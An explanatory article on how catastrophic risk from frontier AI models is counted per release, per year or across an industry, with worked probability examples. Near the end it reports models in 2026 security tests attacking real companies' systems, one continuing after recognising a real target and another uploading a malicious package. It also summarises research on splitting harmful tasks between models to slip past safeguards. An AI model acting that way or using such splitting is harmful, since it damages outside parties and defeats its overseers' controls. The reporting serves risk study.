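# Per-model and cumulative accounting of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

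## What does a risk figure for an AI model measure?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies for preventing catastrophes, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that brings down a power grid, or an AI system acting outside human control. Each policy involves a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is. Per-model accounting makes that judgment for one AI model at a time. Cumulative accounting considers the probability of at least one catastrophe across a set of models, a period of years, or both. A probability has no definite meaning until someone states which models and years it covers, so the same technology can pass under one method and fail under the other.

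A risk figure for an AI model can be meaningfully compared with a regulator's limit only if both use the same harm, set of models, period and baseline. Suppose a developer tests a new model and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the regulator's limit of 1 in 1,000, but neither has specified these four things. The developer may have had a million deaths in mind and the regulator a hundred. The figure might cover this model alone or everything the developer has in service. The period could be the three months until the next model comes out, or the ten years during which people may go on using copies of this one. The figure might also be the whole risk from the model, or only what the model adds to a world that already has others like it.

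### The basic terms

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a general-purpose AI system "frontier" if it can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Newer models have since overtaken the paper's examples (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra), so a tally that covers only frontier models would leave those three out even if people still used them.

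The developer is the company or laboratory that trains a model and decides whether to release it. Many developers keep a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) on their own servers and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

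Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold limits how probable a harm of a given severity may be. In their template, the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage of size X with the help of an AI system may rise by at most Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or carry out further assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, has one for AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Whether a model has crossed that threshold depends on what it can do, while a risk estimate also has to include how many people would try and how many would succeed.

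Absolute risk is the full risk a model poses, with no deduction for what other models already make possible. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with the model and a stated baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack carried out with a model's help is 5 in 10,000. Of those 5, 1 comes from attackers who would have succeeded without any AI, 3 from attackers who would otherwise have used an existing model, and 1 from attackers who needed this particular model. The absolute risk is then 5 in 10,000. The marginal risk is 4 in 10,000 against a world without modern AI and 1 in 10,000 against the world with today's models, and all three figures are correct.

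Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creates a new one, such as an AI system that escapes control. They add that the increase should be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage of the baseline, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They don't specify what the baseline should be, and practice since then has not converged. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines in use.

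### Four units of assessment

The unit of assessment is what a risk figure is counted over. Four units recur in the debate, and each serves a different decision.

| Unit | What the figure covers | The decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Release | One new model or version, over whatever window the assessor picks | The developer decides whether to release now, add safeguards first or hold the model back. |
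| Model lifetime | One model, from release until the last copy stops running | The developer decides whether to take a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights. |
| Year of deployment | Twelve months of service, for one model or for all of a developer's models | The developer or a regulator decides whether models already in service should stay there. |
| Industry-wide | Every developer's models over a stated period | A government decides how much risk from AI the public should bear in total. |

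For a company, the release is the natural unit for measuring risk because its big decisions concern individual releases. Koessler and colleagues expect much of the danger to stem from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. Risk over a model's lifetime is harder to estimate, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control when that lifetime ends.

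A risk figure of 1 in 10,000 per year might apply to each model separately or to everything the developer runs. For a developer with six models in service, the same figure could therefore describe two very different levels of total risk. No single company has the information to calculate an industry-wide figure or the power to keep it down. One reason Anthropic gives for rewriting its policy is that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that is comparable between companies and also captures its build-up across the industry.

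### How the scope of a limit affects its level

Koessler and colleagues made their proposal when, by their account, regulators and scholars were only starting to discuss risk thresholds for frontier AI. They reviewed the limits regulators set in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries but found no good general guidance on defining one, so they tried to work out the main considerations themselves. They argue that someone has to decide which scenarios fall under the limit before anyone can say how much risk is acceptable.

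All else equal, a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because each scenario is only a fraction of the overall risk. For rocket launches, for example, the US aerospace industry replaced three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic release and blast, with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which hardly changed the total risk allowed. An AI developer could easily make the mistake of taking a limit of 1 in 10,000 meant for all catastrophes and applying it separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would roughly triple the total risk allowed.

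Similarly, a shorter time period covers less of the risk and calls for a stricter limit, while a longer one is more comprehensive but harder to assess. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may align well with the yearly business cycle. However, they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, which would put such a program out of scope.

How serious that drawback is depends on whether the developer estimates the risk for the coming year only at release or again every year, which their paper does not explore. Suppose a group starts work with a model's help soon after release and attacks in the third year. A single estimate covering the twelve months after release would not include the attack. With yearly estimates, the attack would count towards the third year's figure, but by then the release decision would be two years old, and if the weights were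 public, the developer could no longer withdraw the model. A yearly count is therefore better suited to supervising models in service than to deciding whether to release one.

The scope also depends on choices about territory and causation. Koessler and colleagues think the territory may have to be unrestricted for AI, since companies serve customers all over the world and the harm can occur anywhere. At a minimum, they say, the harm must be one that would not have occurred but for the model, and a limit might cover only direct effects, so that an attack by a malicious user counts and the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI does not. But if an attacker could have used either of two equally capable models, the harm would still have happened if only one of them had been unavailable, so the "but for" test attributes it to neither. The test assesses each model against a baseline in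 which the other is available.

### Risk tolerance per unit of time

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a time period in its limit on risk. It calls this limit risk tolerance and defines it as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. The preferred form is probability times severity per unit of time, for example less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the limit can use a described scenario instead, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

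The formula and the examples do not quite match. A 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million and a 0.001% yearly chance of losing $500 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a limit on the product does not distinguish between them. The examples instead pair a probability with a severity, which does distinguish the two risks and seems the better reading for catastrophic risk. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators, at least for fatalities, more often use several such pairs, with a lower permitted probability for each higher death toll.

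Campos and colleagues are less definite about which models count. Society's aggregate tolerance suggests an industry-wide figure. They also describe the tolerance as a "budget" that a developer may spend across different capabilities, which suggests a separate figure for each company. The risk register they recommend, a running list of each risk and its current level, records the level for the developer's riskiest model, so adding a second model almost as dangerous would not change the entry. Stating the tolerance per year does not settle whether it applies to the industry, a company or a single model.

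The choice has practical consequences because Campos and colleagues derive everything else from the tolerance. They link it to a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable standard of protection, so that any two of the three determine the third. In their fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. If that 1% has to cover five such models instead of one, either the security must improve or the permitted score must fall.

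### What developers use in practice

Few developers work from a tolerance in this way. Ziosi and colleagues find that criteria for acceptable risk in frontier AI are mostly capability thresholds, which capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual sequence in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). One threshold marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. A second determines whether a model that has crossed the first is safe enough, with safeguards, to deploy or train further. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a threat scenario.

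This is reasonable, because testers can check whether a model solves a task far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But they want companies to set a risk threshold first, work out which capabilities would breach it, and place the capability thresholds accordingly. Companies have largely skipped the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve developers and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. xAI gave a severity of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI gave one of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither said what probability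 of such harm it would accept. The review scored companies against criteria adapted from Campos and colleagues, and the two papers share authors at SaferAI, so the low marks partly reflect how far the policies differ from one proposal. However the policies are scored, they still lack these probabilities.

A capability threshold still has an unstated unit, which is in effect a single model at the time of testing. The developer tests one model and compares the result with the threshold. The result doesn't depend on how many people use the model, how long it stays in service, or how many other models have already crossed the threshold.

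As of early December 2026, no frontier developer or AI regulator appears to have adopted a numeric limit on the probability of catastrophe, so there is no official unit to report. Anthropic (2026) has come closer with its February 2026 policy rewrite, which introduced periodic Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, but the policy's thresholds carry no probabilities. Recent numbers in proposed legislation set a minimum severity instead. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No legislature has passed the bill.

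Experts have not settled on numbers either. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. It remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged Anthropic's policy of the time against a range of tolerable societal risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* gives that range as 0.01% to 0.00000001% per year, so the upper end is 1 in 10,000 per year. If the invented developer's figure covered a year of everything it had in service, it would equal the upper end. If it covered a single release, the developer would have to say how many releases it makes in a year before the figure could be compared with the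 range.

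## How can the same risk pass one limit and fail another?

To compare a risk figure per release with a limit per year, someone must first convert one into the other. Regulators in older industries make this easy by writing the unit into the limit. Under a US aviation rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, that comes to 1 in 1,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues give no such unit in their AI example, in which a company deploys a system even though this makes it 0.01% more likely that someone with bad intentions will obtain a biological weapon with its help. That could mean 0.01% in the first year or 0.01% over the whole time the system is in use.

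The conversions are simple if the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one model does not change the probability of a catastrophe from another. Independence is the natural starting assumption, though it would not hold if several models shared a flaw.

### From one release to several

Let p be the probability that one release leads to a catastrophe, and suppose a developer makes n releases with the same p. The chance that a given release does no such harm is 1 − p. If the risks are independent, the chance that all n of them do no such harm is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The rest is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

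cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the result is almost the same as np, the sum of the separate risks. Multiplying out the bracket gives np − n(n − 1)p²/2 plus smaller terms, and p² is tiny. Six releases at 1 in 20,000 each have a sum of 3 in 10,000 and an exact cumulative risk of 2.9996 in 10,000. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two releases both lead to catastrophe. The error matters when the risks are large. For example, ten risks of 10% each add up to 100%, but the true cumulative risk is 65%.

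### From a period to a rate

Time needs a slightly different formula because it doesn't come in separate units. The hazard rate h is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cut a period of t years into m short slices, and the chance of catastrophe in each slice is about ht/m. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/m)^m, which approaches exp(−ht) as the slices get shorter. So, for a constant hazard rate:

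cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−ht)

The cumulative risk is again close to the product ht when it is small, so two years carry about twice the risk of one. Conversely, a cumulative risk P over t years implies a constant hazard rate h = −ln(1 − P)/t.

Researchers already make this kind of conversion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of whether a pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by certain dates to calculate the annual risks they imply. On the domain experts' forecasts, the annual risk of a genetically engineered pandemic nearly doubles from 2023–2030 to 2030–2050, then declines in the long run. A single constant rate for the whole century would hide both changes.

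### A developer with six releases a year

In a hypothetical example, a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 but doesn't say what the limit covers. A developer releases a new model every two months and keeps each one in service for 18 months. It estimates the risk from each model over those 18 months at 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit.

Eighteen months is a realistic service life for a closed model. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has set a retirement date for it (*Model deprecations*). Anthropic deprecated Claude 3 Opus in June 2025 and tentatively set its retirement for January 2026, about 22 months after the February 2024 date in the model's version name.

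Six releases a year, each in service for a year and a half, mean that nine models are in service at once. If the risk is spread evenly over its 18 months, each model carries 1 in 30,000 a year. Nine of them carry 9 in 30,000, or 3 in 10,000, which is three times the limit. There is a shortcut:

annual risk = releases per year × risk per release

Six times 1 in 20,000 is again 3 in 10,000. The service life doesn't affect the total because the risk per release is fixed. If each release's risk were spread over three years, twice as many models would be in service, each with half the annual risk.

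The shortcut applies only in a steady state, when old models retire as fast as new ones arrive. A developer that starts from nothing has an average of three and a half models in service in its first year and a risk of about 1.2 in 10,000. The risk rises to 2.8 in 10,000 in the second year and reaches 3 in 10,000 in the third. If the developer then stopped releasing models right after its latest launch, the nine models in service would still carry a combined risk of 2.5 in 10,000 before the last one retired. A yearly figure for models in service therefore partly reflects decisions from earlier years, while the shortcut counts the future risk that this year's releases create.

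Suppose there are five such developers. Together they have 45 models in service and an annual risk of 15 in 10,000. Over ten years, the risk is about 1.5% by either the sum or the exact formula.

| What the figure covers | Risk of catastrophe | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One release, over 18 months | 0.5 in 10,000 | Passes |
| One model, for a year | 0.33 in 10,000 | Passes |
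| One developer's nine models, for a year | 3 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Five developers' 45 models, for a year | 15 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Five developers, for ten years | About 150 in 10,000 | Fails |

The models are equally dangerous in every row, so a developer that reports the first row and a critic who cites the last may agree on every fact about the technology.

### When an annual limit is easier to meet

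Counting by the year can also give a lower figure than counting over a model's lifetime. Another invented model has a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 a year, so it passes a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. If it stays in service for two years, its lifetime risk is 1.6 in 10,000, and it fails a limit of 1 in 10,000 over its lifetime. It exceeds that lifetime limit if it stays in service for more than 15 months.

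For a single model, the lifetime risk is higher than the annual risk if the model serves for more than a year at a steady rate. For everything a developer has in service, the shortcut gives an annual risk that is higher than the risk per release if the developer releases more than once a year, and lower if it releases less often than that. A developer that replaces its only model every two years would find the annual limit easier to meet, and the developer with six releases a year would find it harder.

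Each unit also gives developers a different incentive. An annual limit on each model lets a developer run a model for a decade, as long as it passes each year. A lifetime limit gives developers a reason to retire models early, which helps only if the replacement is safer. A developer could withdraw the 0.8-in-10,000 model after 14 months and replace it with a nearly identical one. Both models would pass the lifetime limit, and the public would still face a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 every year.

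### Models with no retirement date

A lifetime risk figure requires an end date. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so such a model has no end date. The time t in the formula 1 − exp(−ht) then has no upper limit, and the cumulative risk approaches certainty at any constant hazard rate h above zero.

Suppose the developer in the main example published one of its models, and the hazard rate stayed at 1 in 30,000 a year. The model's cumulative risk would reach the limit after three years and 3.3 in 10,000 after ten. But a constant rate is a poor assumption over ten years. The rate might fall as users move to newer models and defenders prepare for what the old one can do. It might rise as people learn to remove the model's safeguards and combine it with better tools.

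Whether the rate rises or falls matters more than where it starts. If the rate halved every year, the risk over all future time would add up to about 0.5 in 10,000, and the model would never exceed the limit. If the rate doubled every year, the model would exceed the limit within 20 months. Tests at release provide some evidence about the starting rate but little about how it will change over the next decade, so a lifetime figure for an open-weight model is largely a forecast about the world in which the model will be used. A developer that reports a lifetime figure should at least state how it assumed the rate would change.

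### A real estimate for biological risk

The best-known expert estimate of a catastrophic risk from AI covers the whole world over one year. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change in each of thirteen scenarios about the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

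The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaking (using prompts to defeat a model's safeguards) and a legal requirement that DNA-synthesis companies screen customers and orders.

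The 0.3% forecast for 2028 has no condition attached, so it already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected. The 1.5% figure is 1.2 percentage points higher, or 120 in 10,000 a year.

None of these numbers is for a particular model. To compare them with a per-release limit, we can divide the increase equally among the 30 releases a year in the invented industry of five developers. Each release's share is 4 in 10,000, which fails the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developers also count minor updates, there are 240 releases and each share is 0.5 in 10,000, which passes, though the world's risk is the same. In the scenario with safeguards, the remaining increase is 0.1 percentage points, or a third of 1 in 10,000 for each of the 30 releases. All of them pass, although the increase for the world is ten times the per-release limit.

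There is no reason to think the risk divides equally among models. A small model that knows little virology adds almost nothing, and an attacker would presumably choose the most helpful model available. The experts also answered a question about a world in which AI has a certain ability, but the question didn't specify how many models have it, so their forecasts can't show whether a second model with the same ability would add as much risk as the first, or any at all.

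The total is very uncertain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, but also counted one that did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to mid-2025 LLMs, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecast for an outbreak fell to 0.2%. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which newer models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The trial is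 good evidence about novices with mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists or late-2026 models.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another estimate, for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase of 0.85 percentage points compares with 0.4 and 1.2 in the other two scenarios. Divided among 30 releases, the three increases come to between 1.3 and 4 in 10,000 per release. Changing the number of releases from 30 to 240 affects the per-release figure more than the choice among the three estimates does.

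### How far ahead to count

Whether a risk passes a limit can also depend on the time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four leading AI models' forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause. The median forecast was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the 12-month forecast equals it and the 2030 forecast is 47 times the limit.

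Forecasts by AI models are a new kind of evidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute's human experts gave lower figures of 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the three later dates. The experts' answers also depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress was slow, and 1% and 10% if it was rapid. Still, both the experts and the AI models expected far more risk later than in the coming year or two.

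Multiplying the short-run figure also doesn't give the long-run one. If the AI models' estimate of 0.01% a year held until 2100, the total would be about 0.7%, not 12.3%. Applying the hazard formula in reverse between the dates of their estimates gives about 0.14% a year for late 2027 to 2030, 0.29% for the next two decades, and 0.14% for the second half of the century. An annual limit could catch such a rise only if someone made a new estimate every year.

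*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how choosing the longest possible horizon can go wrong, even though it might seem safest. The paper covers human extinction from any cause and responds to a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that if Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

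Thorstad objects that the calculation works only if "risk" means cumulative risk over the whole billion years. A reduction of that size leaves humanity with at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries. By the first formula above, even that chance requires an average risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many of the writers Thorstad is answering put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. The tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century. Thorstad adds that people alive today have some control over the risk in their own century but very little over the risk in distant ones.

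Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* Thorstad cites, replied in the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Ord accepts the arithmetic and calls risk per period a useful sanity check, but thinks Bostrom's estimate passes it. He argues that the estimate requires only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk eventually falls to a very low level, whether or not the action under evaluation causes the fall. As evidence that such low levels occur, he points to the nautilus family, which has survived for some 500 million years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar case. A commenter on that post objected that the argument for reducing extinction risk then relies on an extra assumption, that future technology can bring all the other risks close to zero.

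Ord is right that an uncertain rate behaves differently from a known one, but this makes almost no difference over the timescales of AI regulation. Suppose the five invented developers' true risk is equally likely to be zero or 30 in 10,000 a year, which averages out at the 15 in the table. Over ten years, the cumulative risk is about 1.5% whether the rate is uncertain or known to be 15. Over a thousand years, it is 78% if the rate is known and 48% if it is uncertain, because there is a 50% chance that the true risk is zero.

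Thorstad's main point does apply here. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 covered all five developers for a century, their combined risk would have to average one in a million a year, 1,500 times lower than in the example. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to tell whether an industry meets such a standard, and today's regulators can't bind the regulators of 2100.

The point about control is more useful for choosing a horizon. One year can be enough for a closed model, which its developer can reassess and withdraw later. When a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the horizon should cover the whole period in which the copies could do harm, even though the estimates for later years will be little better than guesses.

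## When do the risks of several models add up?

The previous section added separate risks to get its totals for nine and 45 models. For small risks, this is accurate only if the models fail independently. Even if they don't, the probability of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single risk, because the most dangerous model poses that much risk by itself. The probability is no higher than the sum of the risks, because the sum includes every case in which a model causes a catastrophe and counts a case more than once if several models do.

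If ten models each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 over the same year, the total risk depends on how often their catastrophes coincide. The total is 1 in 10,000 if they always coincide and 10 in 10,000 if no two ever do. If the risks are independent, the total is 9.9955 in 10,000, close to the upper end, because two independent failures in one year would be extremely rare. The ten figures alone therefore leave the total uncertain by a factor of ten, and an assessor can narrow the range only by finding out how the models are related.

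Both bounds also require each model's risk figure to include every catastrophe the model contributes to while the other models are deployed. Testing one model at a time doesn't provide such a figure.

### Flaws that several models share

Several models can fail together because of a single flaw or false assumption, called a common cause. For example, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this method assumes the raters can recognize good performance. If that assumption fails for models more capable than their raters, it fails for every developer that relies on it.

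Suppose ten models each have a 1 in 10,000 risk, half from a shared assumption and half from independent faults. The shared half counts once and the independent half counts ten times, so the total risk is 0.5 + 5, or 5.5 in 10,000. If the shared part is 90%, the total is 1.9 in 10,000.

A shared flaw lowers the total only if each model's risk stays fixed, and a flaw shared by several safeguards raises that risk. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%. Correlation between safeguards makes harm a billion times more likely in this example, while correlation between ten equally risky models can change their total by a factor of ten at most. The total also doesn't measure how bad the outcome is, and ten models failing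 at once could do far more damage than one.

Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques against seven ways they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ notably. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how often real safeguards fail together.

Researchers have measured shared failure for ordinary errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could have affected the result. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. In the closest comparisons, that is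 roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times as many joint failures as the correlations between pairs of models predict, though the factor is uncertain with so few cases. Measuring overlap only between pairs of models can therefore miss flaws that affect all of them.

Programming errors overlap too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Nogueira et al., 2026) found that programs by different models fail the same tests far more often than they would if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Programs can also fail in different ways because of the same flaw. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 34 partly correct solutions to one problem failed in 16 different patterns, mostly for the same reason. But models don't share every flaw. On another problem,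 four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions with a particular fault, and the strongest models never produced it.

All this is good evidence against treating each company's models as independent by default. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. But the size of the overlap can't be used to estimate how much catastrophic failures would overlap. Models may miss the same mathematics problem because it is hard, which is weak evidence about whether they would all help the same attacker.

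In a more serious case, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an outside firm, had run the tests for all four. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had left internet access open by mistake and that the name of a fictional target matched a real web address. A spokesperson described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later confirmed that Google's case had the same cause (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

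Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four labs losing control of four models would be evidence about what models can do, whereas one misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem. An assessor who counted four independent failures would have overestimated the evidence.

Anthropic examined incidents involving four of its own models. An open internet connection was a common cause, but each model also contributed a risk of its own, because the models did not all behave alike once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In a later simulation of that incident, Mythos 5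 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### Replacement and overdetermination

Which models count toward the total risk depends on whether new models replace old ones. A closed model stops contributing once its developer retires it, unless someone has stolen the weights. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each with an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and retires the old model whenever a new one arrives. Over ten years, the cumulative risk is about 10 in 10,000. If the developer published the weights instead, and every model stayed in use and as dangerous as at release, ten models would be in use by the tenth year. The ten-year risk would then be 1 + 2 + … + 10, or about 55 in 10,000.

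The second figure is probably too high. People who move to a newer model mostly stop using the old one, even if copies remain on their computers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an attacker would usually have something better than a five-year-old model. Old copies matter most where they have an advantage over newer models, such as weaker safeguards.

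A release can also reduce the total risk if the new model replaces a riskier one. If a model with a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 a year replaces one with a risk of 1 in 10,000, the annual total falls by 0.2 in 10,000, even though an assessment of the new model alone would show a risk of 0.8 in 10,000.

A catastrophe is overdetermined if either of two models alone would have been enough to cause it. The "but for" test then attributes the harm to neither model. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 with both models in service, each model's marginal risk is zero when measured against a world that contains the other. The marginal risks therefore add up to zero, even though the actual risk is 1 in 10,000.

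*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two of them was enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma, so each mining company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

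### Models that are more dangerous together

Models are complementary if together they enable something that neither could do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by pairing a capable frontier model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that seldom refused but often lacked the skill. They gave the frontier model the difficult parts of each task that looked harmless and the weaker model the easier, harmful parts, so the frontier model never received a harmful request and its safeguards never failed.

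Jones and colleagues tested whether splitting a task between two models could produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each and tried every pairing of three Claude 3 models with five open-weight models. For comparison, they gave each model the whole task in a single prompt. They also had each model do both parts of the split task by itself, because splitting a task might help even without a second model. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

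Other pairings gained less. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus, so Mixtral alone could already do most of what the pair could. Jones and colleagues also found that combining models gave better results in producing explicit images, manipulative social media posts and scripts for hacking.

The experiments have clear limits. An AI model wrote the programming questions and another judged the answers, and the manipulation test used simulated readers. The researchers didn't try every way of getting past the frontier models' safeguards, and an attacker who got past them might not need a second model. The models are also several generations old, so the 43% figure is weak evidence about today's systems, though the mechanism doesn't depend on any particular model.

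Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in service, because every new model, whoever develops it, creates new combinations. The 45 models in the previous section's invented industry form 990 pairs, and one more model would add 45. Testing every pair would be impractical, so an assessor would have to choose pairs whose strengths complement each other.

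Complementarity and overdetermination distort risk figures in opposite ways. In the following example with two models, all risks are in units of 1 in 10,000:

| Relation between the two models | Risk of each if the other did not exist | Fall in total risk if one is withdrawn | Total risk with both in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overdetermined: either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
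| Complementary: both are needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The risk figures for each model alone add up to 2 in the overdetermined case, which is twice the true total, and to 0 in the complementary case. The reductions in risk from withdrawing each model in turn add up to 0 in the overdetermined case and 2 in the complementary case. Both methods give the right sum only when the models are independent.

### Misuse

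Williams and colleagues ask when a company could weaken its safeguards to match those on a competitor's equally capable but less protected model without increasing the total risk of misuse. They give three conditions: attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. If all three hold, a second equally risky model does not add to the total risk.

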